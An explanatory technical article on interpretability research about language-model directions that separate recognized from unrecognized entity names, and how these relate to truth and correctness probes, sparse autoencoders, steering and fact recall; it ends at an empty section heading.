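# Known- and unknown-entity directions in language models and their overlap with truth probes

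## Recognizing a name, knowing a fact and judging a statement

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. To do this, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and interpretability researchers look for patterns in them. One pattern separates names that the model recognizes from names that it does not. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found it in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. It may help explain why a model sometimes declines to answer a question about an obscure person and sometimes makes up an answer. Other researchers look for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones, hoping to build a lie detector for language models.

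A model can hardly judge whether a town lies in Estonia if its training text never mentioned the town, so part of a truth probe's success could come from the signal for recognized names. It is hard to tell whether this happens as long as the word "know" covers several different things.

### Five notions that come apart

Tokyo is a famous city, and two sentences about it are *The city of Tokyo is in Japan* and *The city of Tokyo is in Peru*. Paide is a real but little-known small town in Estonia, and the matching sentences are *The city of Paide is in Estonia* and *The city of Paide is in Peru*. Torvekal is an invented name, used in the sentence *The city of Torvekal is in Peru*.

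Popularity is a fact about the world, or about what people write, and Tokyo would be more popular than Paide even if no language model existed. Researchers measure it with proxies that agree only partly. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) studied OLMo, a family of models whose whole training corpus is public. They counted how often 2,000 entities occur in its 7.4 trillion tokens and compared the counts with Wikipedia page views. For places the rank correlation was 0.826, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was this high largely because the sample held only the 200 most mentioned and the 200 least mentioned places. Sorting the 400 into the right halves and ordering each half at random would already give 0.75. Among the 200 least mentioned places the correlation was −0.022. Page views can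 therefore separate well-known places like Tokyo from obscure ones like Paide, but they don't help rank the obscure ones.

Here, an entity is familiar to the degree that the model's activations mark it as recognized. Familiarity is therefore a state of the network rather than a count of mentions, though frequent mention in the training text presumably produces it. Familiarity also has no direct bearing on how a sentence will end. In a typical left-to-right language model, the activations at a token depend only on that token and those before it, so the activations at "Tokyo" are identical in a true sentence and a false one that match up to that word.

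Knowing an entity's attributes takes more than recognizing its name. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, describes asking successive models about Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but made up the names of its challenges; by February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. This is one anecdote, but such partial knowledge is common. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, collected facts about 3,669 players, films, cities and songs. Gemma 2 2B, a small model, got at least one attribute right and at least one wrong for 1,865 of them. Similarly, a small model may correctly place Tokyo in Japan but get the year it became a city wrong.

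The truth of a statement depends on Estonia and Peru and on no model at all. Torvekal is the odd case. One could call the sentence about it false, since there is no such city in Peru, but *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) files statements of this sort under a third label, "Neither". Under the same label it puts statements from fiction, even those that are true within the story. A sentence about a city in a famous novel can thus be highly familiar and still lack a truth value in the real world. (Familiarity in that work is an estimate of what the training data contained, not a measurement of activations.)

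Finally, once someone asks the model a question, its own answer can be right or wrong. A model can answer correctly without knowing the fact. When Li tested models on the research fields of little-known computer scientists, he also required them to name a paper, system, institution or co-author, because a model that knew nothing about the person could answer correctly by guessing a common field. A model asked where Paide is might likewise guess Estonia from the spelling of the name.

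A model can still be wrong about a well-known subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted the answers of LLaMA-3-8B, a small model from Meta, by the popularity of the subject. The model answered correctly 5% of the time in the least popular group and 52% of the time in the most popular. In the most popular group, 14% of all answers were associated hallucinations, which are wrong answers that depend strongly on what the model has learned about the subject. Another 34% were unassociated hallucinations, which depend little on what it has learned.

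Larger models' claims can even be less accurate for more popular entities. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared models' claims about entities with reference facts, using 200 entities at each of three levels of popularity. From the lowest level to the highest, the share of reference facts that GPT-5.4 produced rose from 0.34 to 0.472, but the share of its claims that were correct fell from 0.69 to 0.622. Both shares rose for DeepSeek V3.2 and hardly changed for Llama 4 Scout.

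For a hypothetical small model that has seen the name Paide a few times and learned nothing else about it, the results for the five sentences are as follows.

| Sentence | Popular city? | Name recognized? | Country known? | Statement true? | Own answer to "Which country is it in?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo is in Japan | yes | yes | yes | yes | right |
| Tokyo is in Peru | yes | yes | yes | no | right |
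| Paide is in Estonia | no | weakly | no | yes | right only by luck |
| Paide is in Peru | no | weakly | no | no | right only by luck |
| Torvekal is in Peru | no | no | nothing to know | neither | no country is right |

Truth is the only column that changes between two sentences about the same city.

### Directions, probes and interventions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each token position a transformer keeps one vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, the vector for token *i* after layer ℓ is

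$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here *a* is the output of the attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier positions, and *m* is the output of the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time. Layers add to the vector rather than replacing it, so information from an early layer can remain available to later ones.

A direction is a fixed vector *d* in this space. Projecting an activation *x* onto a direction of length 1 means taking the dot product *d · x*, which gives a single number. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) compares each direction to a slider that attention and MLPs push up or down as a token passes through the model. If a direction separates recognized from unrecognized names, "Tokyo" and "Torvekal" are at opposite ends of its slider.

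Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposites. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, two directions drawn at random typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even a cosine of 0.2 is more than chance would give. A cosine near zero proves less than it seems to, however. The scores that two directions give on real text correlate according to

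$$\frac{u^{T}\Sigma v}{\sqrt{(u^{T}\Sigma u)(v^{T}\Sigma v)}}$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, a table of how their coordinates vary together. Two directions at right angles can therefore still produce scores that rise and fall in step.

The usual way to find a direction for a labelled property is to train a linear probe, and there are two common recipes. The simpler one averages the activations of the positive examples, averages those of the negative examples, and subtracts:

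$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

Logistic regression instead learns a weight vector *w* and a constant *b*. It turns the score *w · x + b* into a probability with the S-shaped logistic function and adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The direction of *w* can differ from the difference of means. Suppose that truth lies along one direction and another property, such as topic, lies along a direction not quite at right angles to it. Logistic regression will tilt its direction away from the topic direction because that separates the training examples better, while the difference of means does not tilt. Marks and Tegmark (2023) point out in *The Geometry of Truth* that the tilted direction can classify similar data better and still be a worse guide to the direction along which the model represents truth.

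Accuracy can be a misleading measure of a probe when one label is more common than the other. Tamoyan and colleagues trained probes to distinguish facts a model could recall from facts it could not. On Pythia 70M, a very small model, the probe reached 82% accuracy, the same as the baseline, and its AUROC was 0.551. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.0, whatever the mix of labels. On Gemma 2 2B, the same method reached an AUROC of 0.896.

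That number depends on how Tamoyan and colleagues labeled the facts. They ranked all possible tokens by how likely the model was to produce them, and counted a fact as known if more of the right answer's tokens were in the top 500 than in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary. They counted it as forgotten if the reverse was true. A token ranked 400th therefore counts toward a fact being known, although the model would not give it as an answer. Leaving out the middle of the ranking also makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

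A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without labels. It is a second network, trained on a model's activations, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The SAEs that Ferrando and colleagues used first encode an activation *x* into a long list of latent activations,

$$a(x) = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(x W_{enc} + b_{enc})$$

and then reconstruct it as

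$$\hat{x} = a(x) W_{dec} + b_{dec}$$

The two *W* are weight matrices, and the two *b* are constant vectors. JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold θ to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. (This θ is unrelated to the difference of means.) Training minimizes the squared error between *x* and its reconstruction plus a penalty on the number of nonzero latents. Each latent's direction is its row in *W_dec*. Training doesn't specify what each latent should represent, so researchers have to infer its meaning afterwards from the texts on which it is active.

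Probes and SAEs show that information is present in the activations. They do not show that the model makes use of it, and for that researchers intervene. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha d$$

If adding the direction for unrecognized names at "Tokyo" makes the model decline to say where Tokyo is, the direction can influence the answer. Projecting a direction out goes the opposite way and asks whether the model needs it. For every matrix *W* that writes into the residual stream, Ferrando and colleagues removed the part that lies along *d* (here a row vector of length 1),

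$$W^{new} = W - W d^{T} d$$

after which no layer can write along that direction any more. A steering result can come from pushing the model into a state that it never reaches by itself. Removal does not have this weakness to the same degree, though it may damage other functions that share the direction.

### How a model recalls a fact

Geva and colleagues traced how GPT-2 (the version with 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) get from a name to an answer. They gave each model about 1,200 unfinished sentences that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and blocked one part of the computation at a time.

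Recall begins at the last token of the subject's name, where the early layers add many associations to the token's vector. For "Iron Man", the vocabulary tokens closest to this vector included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper-middle layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens came from Wikipedia passages about the subject. The MLPs add most of these associations. Switching off the early MLPs in GPT-2 cut the share of related tokens by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

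Meanwhile, information from the rest of the sentence, which specifies the kind of attribute wanted, reaches the last token of the prompt. Blocking attention from the last token to the words outside the name lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%. Somewhat later, attention in the middle and upper layers takes information from the enriched representation of the subject, and blocking this step lowered the probability by up to 60%.

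The model then produces the attribute in those upper layers. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, at least one attention sublayer wrote a vector whose top token was the model's final answer. That answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the upper layers selected it from many other associations.

On this account, in *The city of Tokyo is in*, early layers add information about Japan and much else to the representation of "Tokyo", and upper layers select the country at the word "in". The model has little information to add for Paide, and for Torvekal it has only what the spelling suggests. The expected continuation is still a country, though, and the model has to rank some token first.

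How far this account applies to other models is partly open. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated such tests on 17 models. Early MLPs mattered most in the GPT and LLaMA families, but early attention contributed more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. One of their tests did not support this difference, because corrupting the early attention output in those models barely changed the result. Setting that output to zero, a stronger intervention, did change it. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same two places active in every language model it examined, early layers at the entity's tokens and middle-to-late layers at the last token, with both attention and MLPs involved. These places seem to vary less between models than the relative contributions of attention and MLPs. Geva and colleagues kept only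 queries that the model answered correctly, so their account covers successful recall but not what happens instead when there is no fact to find.

### Truth probes and correctness probes

The standard way to build a truth probe originated with the datasets of Marks and Tegmark. Their best-known dataset uses the same template as the sentences about Tokyo and Paide. They wrote one true sentence and one false one for each city in a list of world cities, and drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country occurred in the true sentences. Otherwise a probe could have done well by learning that sentences ending in "China" tend to be true.

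"The Geometry of Truth" uses only cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants in widely recognized countries, to get statements that the models could very likely recognize as true or false. This includes Tokyo but excludes Paide, a small town in Estonia.

"The Geometry of Truth" chooses where in the sentence to probe by running LLaMA-2 models on a false statement ("Chicago is in Canada") and replacing single activations with those from a true one ("Toronto is in Canada"). Apart from the city's name and the end of the prompt, the activations that affected the model's verdict were at the statement's last word and its full stop. The probe therefore uses the residual stream at the full stop, after the model has processed the whole claim, and learns to separate true statements from false ones by difference of means or logistic regression.

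Such a probe might only register how probable the text is, so Marks and Tegmark tested for this. For the city sentences, truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives the text correlate at 0.85. For negated sentences such as *The city of Tokyo is not in Japan*, the correlation is −0.63, because "Japan" is still the likely ending. Probes trained on likelihood did worse than chance on datasets where truth and likelihood diverge. In the larger models, by contrast, probes trained on comparisons of numbers reached over 95% accuracy on statements about Spanish vocabulary.

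Marks and Tegmark also used the probe directions to steer the model. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction from the city sentences scored 0.77, while the logistic-regression direction from the same sentences scored 0.13, although both kinds of probe classified about equally well. The difference-of-means direction for likely text scored 0.70, even though it is poor at telling true from false. They could not explain this result, and it makes the steering evidence weaker than the evidence from transfer between datasets.

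*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for why a truth direction should exist. They trained a one-layer toy transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true ones, and false alongside false, so telling them apart helps to predict what comes next. The model first memorized individual facts and only much later came to separate true from false along a line. If large models learn in the same order, truth signals depend on stored facts, and a model that has stored nothing about Paide has no basis for a truth signal at the end of the sentence.

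*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) still trains its truth probes with Marks and Tegmark's protocol, but warns that the probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. Marks and Tegmark also noted that they could not separate "true" from "commonly believed" because they used only simple, uncontroversial statements.

A correctness probe is also a direction that gives a score, but its training examples differ from a truth probe's. The researcher asks the model a question, records the activations, lets it answer, and labels the example by whether the answer was right. The label therefore depends on the model. "In which country is Paide?" gets one label for a model that answers Estonia and another for a model that answers Finland, whereas the statement *Paide is in Peru* is false for every model. Marks and Tegmark made the same distinction when they left question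 answering out of their definition of truth. The probe of Tamoyan and colleagues is similar to a correctness probe in that it takes the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has produced any answer, but its labels come from token rankings rather than finished answers.

A probe is trained to find a direction that fits the labels, so it may detect any property that correlates with them in the training data instead of the one the researcher intended. Small models, at least, answer correctly more often about names they recognize than about names they don't, and Marks and Tegmark tested truth on cities that nearly every model recognizes. A truth probe or correctness probe that works may therefore be detecting any of the five properties: the popularity of the entity, the model's recognition of the name, its knowledge of the attribute, the truth of the statement, or the correctness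 of its own answer.

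## Finding the signal by comparing known with unknown entities

Finding a familiarity direction requires a list of names the model recognizes and a list of names it doesn't. Researchers can't observe recognition directly, so they sort names by something they can measure. Ferrando and colleagues used the model's answers about each entity, while others have used fame, page views or counts from the training text. The choice affects what the resulting signal can mean.

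### Sorting the entities

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, along with several attributes of each. The song attributes were artist, album, publication year and genre, and the city attributes were country, population, elevation and coordinates. The 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 predicted each attribute, and a program compared the predictions with Wikidata, allowing for small differences in spelling.

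Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded entities with only one right answer, since that could easily be luck. The rule is rather strict for cities, because the country is the only attribute that isn't a number. If a model placed Tokyo in Japan but got all the numbers wrong, Tokyo would drop out of the dataset. They wanted a reasonable split rather than a perfect one, and acknowledge that a model may correctly guess some attributes of an entity it doesn't know, or may know an entity but fail on the particular attributes in the dataset.

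All the names, including the unknown ones, come from Wikidata, so none are invented like Torvekal. The search used half of the entities, tuning used 10%, and later tests used the remaining 40%.

For each entity, Ferrando and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last token of the name, where the recall of a fact begins. They passed it through the SAEs of Gemma Scope, a public collection with an SAE for every layer of Gemma 2. This gave them a list of the active latents for each entity at each layer.

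### The separation score

A useful latent is active on most entities of one group and on few of the other. For latent *j* in layer ℓ, let *f* be the fraction of entities in a group on which its activation is above zero. The separation scores are the differences between the two fractions:

$$s^{known}_{\ell,j} = f^{known}_{\ell,j} - f^{unknown}_{\ell,j} \qquad s^{unknown}_{\ell,j} = f^{unknown}_{\ell,j} - f^{known}_{\ell,j}$$

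Suppose a latent is active on 12 of 200 known cities and 204 of 300 unknown ones. The fractions are 0.06 and 0.68, so the latent's unknown score is 0.62 and its known score is −0.62. A perfect detector of unknown cities would have an unknown score of 1, and a latent active on the same fraction of both groups would score 0.

The score doesn't depend on how strongly a latent is active. It also doesn't distinguish between missing unknown entities and activating on known ones. A latent scores 0.5 if it is active on half of the unknown entities and none of the known ones, or if it is active on all of the unknown entities and half of the known ones.

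A latent can also score well on one type of entity for a reason that has little to do with recognition. If most of the players that Gemma 2 knows have played in the NBA, a latent for the NBA will separate known players from unknown ones, but it will be useless for songs. Ferrando and colleagues therefore computed each latent's score separately for the four types, took the lowest of the four, and chose the latent for which this lowest score was highest:

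$$\text{unknown-entity latent} = \arg\max_{\ell,j}\; \min_{t}\; s^{unknown,t}_{\ell,j}$$

Here *t* runs over players, films, cities and songs. They chose the known-entity latent the same way. The invented scores below illustrate the rule.

| Latent | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

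Latent A has the better average, but the rule picks latent B because B works for every type. The rule does not guard against other properties that separate the groups in all four types. If well-known players, films, cities and songs tended to have English names and obscure ones did not, the rule could pick a latent for English names.

Ferrando and colleagues also removed all latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, because these are not specific to entity names.

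In Gemma 2 2B, the scores of the best latents rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then stayed roughly level. The best lowest-of-four score rose similarly, so the latents that work for every type of entity are also concentrated in the middle layers. The top-scoring known-entity latent was active on LeBron James, San Francisco and the film *12 Angry Men*. The top-scoring unknown-entity latent was active on Wilson Brown (a nonexistent basketball player), a city called Anthon and a film called *20 Angry Men*.

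### Songs from after the cutoff, and a second model family

Picking the best of many latents by their scores makes those scores somewhat too high. Ferrando and colleagues therefore tested the selected latents on the titles of 283 songs released after August 2024, which they give as the models' knowledge cutoff. They also repeated the search on Llama 3.1 8B with a separate collection of SAEs, LlamaScope. The table shows the share of the new titles on which each latent was active.

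| Latent | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| For unknown entities | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| For known entities | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The unknown-entity latent was more often active in all three models, as expected if the latents track recognition. But the latents are far from perfect detectors. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the titles activated neither latent, so an inactive unknown-entity latent doesn't mean the model recognizes a name. Some activations of the known-entity latent may not be errors, because new songs can share a title with older ones, and Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some titles may occur in the training text.

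The search in Llama 3.1 8B found the same pattern across layers as in Gemma 2, with the strongest and most general latents in the middle layers. The finding therefore does not depend on one model family or one set of SAEs.

### Well-known, obscure and invented names

Ferrando and colleagues compared two groups of entities, while the preprint *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared three to help distinguish a signal that separates famous names from obscure ones from a signal that separates real names from invented ones. It tested four models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters from the Bielik family, which is built for Polish. For each of four domains (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), Brzezinka collected 42 well-known entities, such as the footballer Robert Lewandowski, 42 real but obscure ones, and 42 invented names that look Polish. Each model received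 504 prompts, one per entity, asking in Polish who or what the entity is and requesting a one-sentence answer. Brzezinka labelled the entities by judging which were famous, not by the models' answers.

Brzezinka measured activations mainly at the last token of the prompt, a few tokens after the name, because the activations at the name itself depend more directly on its spelling. He tested two kinds of signal there. One was an ordinary linear probe, trained by logistic regression to separate two of the groups. The other needed no training and measured how widely activity spreads over the neurons inside an MLP. If *aᵢ* is the activation of neuron *i*, its share of the total is

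$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

and the inverse participation ratio is the sum of the squared shares, $\sum_i p_i^2$. It equals 1 if a single neuron carries all the activity and 0.001 if 1,000 neurons are equally active. Brzezinka also used the entropy of the shares, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is low when activity is concentrated. He calls both measures dispersion. Neither is a direction, because neither depends on which neurons are active.

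For athletes, the AUROCs across the four models were as follows.

| Contrast | Dispersion | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known and invented | 0.946–0.984 | 0.990–1.000 |
| Well-known and obscure | 0.971–1.000 | 0.998–1.000 |
| Obscure and invented | 0.699–0.824 | 0.819–0.913 |

These scores come from the best layer, and choosing that layer raises the score expected from guessing above 0.5. To account for this, Brzezinka shuffled the labels for well-known and invented athletes many times and repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. Only 5% of the shuffled runs scored above a threshold that was between 0.70 and 0.74, depending on the model and the signal. The first two contrasts score far above this threshold, but the lowest dispersion score for obscure and invented athletes does not exceed it. When he chose the layer using half of the athletes and tested it on the other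 half, the scores for well-known and invented names stayed between 0.93 and 0.99.

The dispersion scores depend on how extreme activations are capped. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the entropy measure had an AUROC of 0.944 with Brzezinka's setting and between 0.890 and 0.910 with three other settings.

Probes trained on one domain also worked on others, with an average AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99 depending on the model. The large failures all involved cities. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on cities reached only 0.637 on athletes. The prompts used "what is" for cities and "who is" for people, so Brzezinka repeated the test for cities and writers with the same neutral question for both. Probes trained on writers then separated well-known from invented cities almost perfectly in every model, but the largest model's probe trained on cities still reached only 0.816 on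 writers. A probe that appears to detect familiarity can therefore depend partly on how the question is worded.

As a control, Brzezinka ran the same Polish prompts on two Gemma-4 models, which Google did not build specifically for Polish. Dispersion separated well-known from invented names less well in these models, with an average AUROC of 0.83 in the smaller and 0.91 in the larger. The separation was weakest for athletes and musicians, whose fame is most local to Poland. This is expected if the signal depends on the model's exposure to an entity rather than on the entity's place in a list of famous people.

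### Degrees of familiarity

Telling a national hero from an invented person is easy, and even the smallest Bielik model did it nearly perfectly, but this doesn't show whether familiarity is an on-off property or comes in degrees. To find out, Brzezinka (2026) built a second dataset in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*. For each of the same four domains, he drew 300 real entities from Wikidata, 30 from each of ten popularity levels, defined as deciles of page views on Polish Wikipedia over 12 months. With 60 invented names per domain, the dataset has 1,440 entities.

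He asked twelve models a question about each entity and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model answered. The twelve were the four Bielik models, three from PLLuM, another Polish family, two from Gemma-4, and three from Qwen3, a multilingual family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The larger PLLuM models are Llama and Mistral models trained further on Polish text.

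For each model, Brzezinka trained a probe to separate names in the three most popular deciles from invented names, and used the probe's estimated probability that a name is real as a familiarity score. He then computed the rank correlation between this score and page views for the real entities only.

| Family | Rank correlation with page views, by model size |
|---|---|
| Bielik | 1.5B: 0.351; 4.5B: 0.431; 7B: 0.441; 11B: 0.567 |
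| PLLuM | 4B: 0.294; 8B: 0.359; 12B: 0.277 |
| Gemma-4 | 4B: 0.093; 12B: 0.092 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B: 0.076; 4B: −0.005; 14B: 0.111 |

In Bielik-11B, the score rises with popularity across the whole range. In Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-14B, it is higher for real names than for invented ones but hardly changes between the least and most popular deciles. Size alone does not produce the gradient, since Qwen3 gains almost nothing between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters.

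Two of the PLLuM models can be compared more directly, because the models they were built on are public. The correlation was 0.102 for Mistral-NeMo-12B and 0.277 for the PLLuM model built on it. It was 0.193 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.359 for the PLLuM model built on it. Brzezinka attributes the increase to the Polish text, but the PLLuM models also went through their own instruction tuning, which may explain part of it.

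The contrast between families is less clear for dispersion, which has a correlation of 0.189 in Gemma-4-12B and −0.002 in the smallest PLLuM model. Models from the same family also share much of their training data and methods, so Brzezinka treats his sample as closer to four families than to twelve independent models.

The correlation of 0.57 is lower than the average of 0.75 that he found in a pilot test on the real entities in his earlier dataset, but those entities were either famous or obscure, and sampling only extremes inflates rank correlations, as with the places that Mozafari and colleagues sampled. Their results also suggest that page views measure exposure poorly at the bottom of the range, so some of the missing correlation may come from the page views rather than the models. However, the probe's positive examples were all popular, which ties its score to popularity by design.

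### Amount of knowledge and training frequency

A model that has read more about an entity usually also knows more about it, and one can train a probe to predict this directly. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, collected about five questions for each of 3,472 entities and recorded the share that each model answered correctly. Their probe, called KEEN, predicts this share from the entity's name alone. The model processes "This document describes" followed by the name, and the probe takes the activations at the last token of the name from three layers about three quarters of the way up. It rescales and averages them into a vector *z* and computes

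$$f(z) = \sigma(\theta \cdot z)$$

where σ is the logistic function and θ is the learned direction.

The probe's predictions for entities it had not seen in training correlated with the models' accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 across six models from the GPT-2, Pythia, LLaMA 2 and Vicuna families. Wikipedia page views correlated at only 0.25 to 0.32. This comparison somewhat favors the probe, because a few very popular entities have so many page views that they dominate the correlation. When Gottesman and Geva used a logarithm of page views with a threshold, the probe still did better in every test, but page views came within 0.01 of it in predicting the accuracy of biographies written by Vicuna 13B.

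The activations at a name thus contain information about the model's knowledge that page views do not. Some of this information may be about the type of entity rather than the individual. In another version of the probe, Gottesman and Geva replaced the activations with scores for how strongly those activations promote each token in the vocabulary. Tokens such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" raised the predicted accuracy, while word fragments and abbreviations lowered it. They interpret this as a map of clusters and gaps in the model's knowledge. But if a model does well on politicians in general, such a probe can give a high score to any politician. The probe also cannot identify which facts about an entity the model can recall. In their example, a prediction of 55% accuracy for Napoleon would not show that the model cannot name his military academy.

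To test how the probe responds when a model's knowledge changes, Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one entity at a time, for 20 entities, and applied the probe they had trained before fine-tuning. On average, the model's accuracy on the chosen entity rose by 0.16 and the probe's score rose by 0.18.

The model meanwhile got worse at questions about other entities, but the probe's scores for them stayed roughly constant. In a group of 85 such entities, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24 while the average score went from 0.46 to 0.49. The information was still in the activations, since accuracy returned almost to its original level when Gottesman and Geva copied the entity's activations from a middle layer into the second-to-last layer, skipping most of the later layers. The probe's score therefore reflects what the activations at the name contain, even when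 the model no longer uses it in an answer.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied exposure by counting words in the training text. They examined about 25 relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city, in two OLMo models and GPT-J. For each relation, they asked whether a single linear formula,

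$$o \approx Ws + b$$

could replace the model's own computation. Here *s* is the vector for the subject in a middle layer, and *o* is the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. They estimated *W* and *b* from eight examples. To test the formula, they used it to edit the subject's vector so that the model would give the answer that belongs to another subject, for example "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis. The share of successful edits is called causality.

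For the OLMo models, they also counted how often each subject and object had appeared in the same training sequence by each of eight points in training. Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with these joint counts, 0.66 with subject frequency and 0.59 with object frequency. Average causality passed 0.9 once the subjects and objects of a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it did not matter whether they reached this count early or late in training. A regression model could also use the quality of the linear formulas to estimate how often terms occurred in the training text, even for a model it had not been fitted on.

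This work concerns facts rather than recognition, and its correlations compare whole relations rather than single entities. Still, it makes the idea that exposure shapes activations in a regular way more plausible. It also gives a reason to expect recognition and knowledge to differ, because recognizing the name "Tokyo" presumably depends on how often a model has read it, while representing a fact that links Tokyo to Japan seems to depend more on how often the model has read the two names together.

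### Odd spelling and rare tokens

A less interesting explanation for all of these signals is that unfamiliar names often look unusual. A name like Torvekal may split into fragments that rarely occur together, and activations could reflect this without involving any memory of cities. Any name that a model has never seen is rare as a whole, so the question is whether its parts, such as letters, tokens and their order, are enough to explain the results.

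The signal also appears when all the names are real, so it doesn't only mark invented strings. Ferrando and colleagues chose their latents using only Wikidata entities, which are real, and the new songs also had real titles. In three of the four Bielik models, well-known athletes were at least as easy to separate from obscure athletes as from invented ones.

Famous names can still have parts that are more common than those of obscure names. The tokenizer of the two smaller Bielik models splits well-known athletes' names into 3.2 tokens on average and obscure athletes' names into 4.0, and token count alone separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.694. With the tokenizer of the two larger models, that AUROC is only 0.518, which is close to guessing. Dispersion nevertheless reached AUROCs of 1.000 and 0.971 in those models, so token count cannot explain the result.

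Brzezinka treats the dispersion AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82 between obscure and invented athletes as an upper limit on the effect of spelling. He reasons that the models have about equally little information about either group, so any difference must come mostly from the form of the names. The limit isn't strict, because famous names may differ from invented ones in form more than obscure names do.

The larger dataset has tighter controls. Brzezinka chose the invented names so that token count would not distinguish them from real ones, and across the tokenizers of all four families, token count separates the two with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.52. He also trained a classifier on character n-grams (short sequences of letters), without access to a language model's activations, and it reached 0.786. On the same task, the probes for the largest model of each family reached 0.934 for Bielik, 0.903 for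 PLLuM, 0.871 for Gemma-4 and 0.859 for Qwen3.

Much of the difference between known and unknown names can therefore be detected from their form alone, though the probes score 0.07 to 0.15 higher than the n-gram classifier. A classifier with more training names, or with data on how common each surname is, might exceed the n-gram result, which Brzezinka calls a ceiling for what surface form can achieve. The probes' margin is smallest for Gemma-4 and Qwen3, the two families whose scores barely follow popularity. Their probes may depend more on how natural a name looks and less on recognition of the individual entity, although four models are too few to establish this.

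Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether the latents only track how predictable a token is. On a large sample of web text, they compared each latent's activation with the probability the model gave the token. Across three models, no correlation was above 0.07. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the known-entity latent of Gemma 2 2B is active on only 0.6% of tokens. An on-off signal that rare would have a correlation of only about 0.08 with token probability even if the average probability differed by a full standard deviation when it was on, and the measured correlation was 0.067. For the unknown-entity latent of the same model, the correlation was zero to three decimal places. That fits better with their conclusion that the latents don't just track predictability, though they note that tokens on which unknown-entity latents are active tend to be somewhat less probable than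 others.

A probe might also depend on the wording of the question. When Brzezinka replaced the Polish question with an English one and left the names unchanged, probes trained in one language kept 96–101% of their AUROC in the other. On entities that the probes had not seen in training, they kept 98–100% for the Bielik models but only 74–93% for the two Gemma-4 models.

The best evidence that spelling alone doesn't explain the scores comes from comparisons in which the names stay the same and only the training changes. When Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned LLaMA 2 on paragraphs about an entity, that entity's score rose even though its name had the same letters and tokens as before, and the scores of other entities hardly moved. Each PLLuM model has the same tokenizer as the model it started from and was tested on the same names, but its scores follow popularity more closely. Spelling may still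 affect the scores, but both results show that exposure contributes something spelling cannot explain.

### Recognition, knowledge and use

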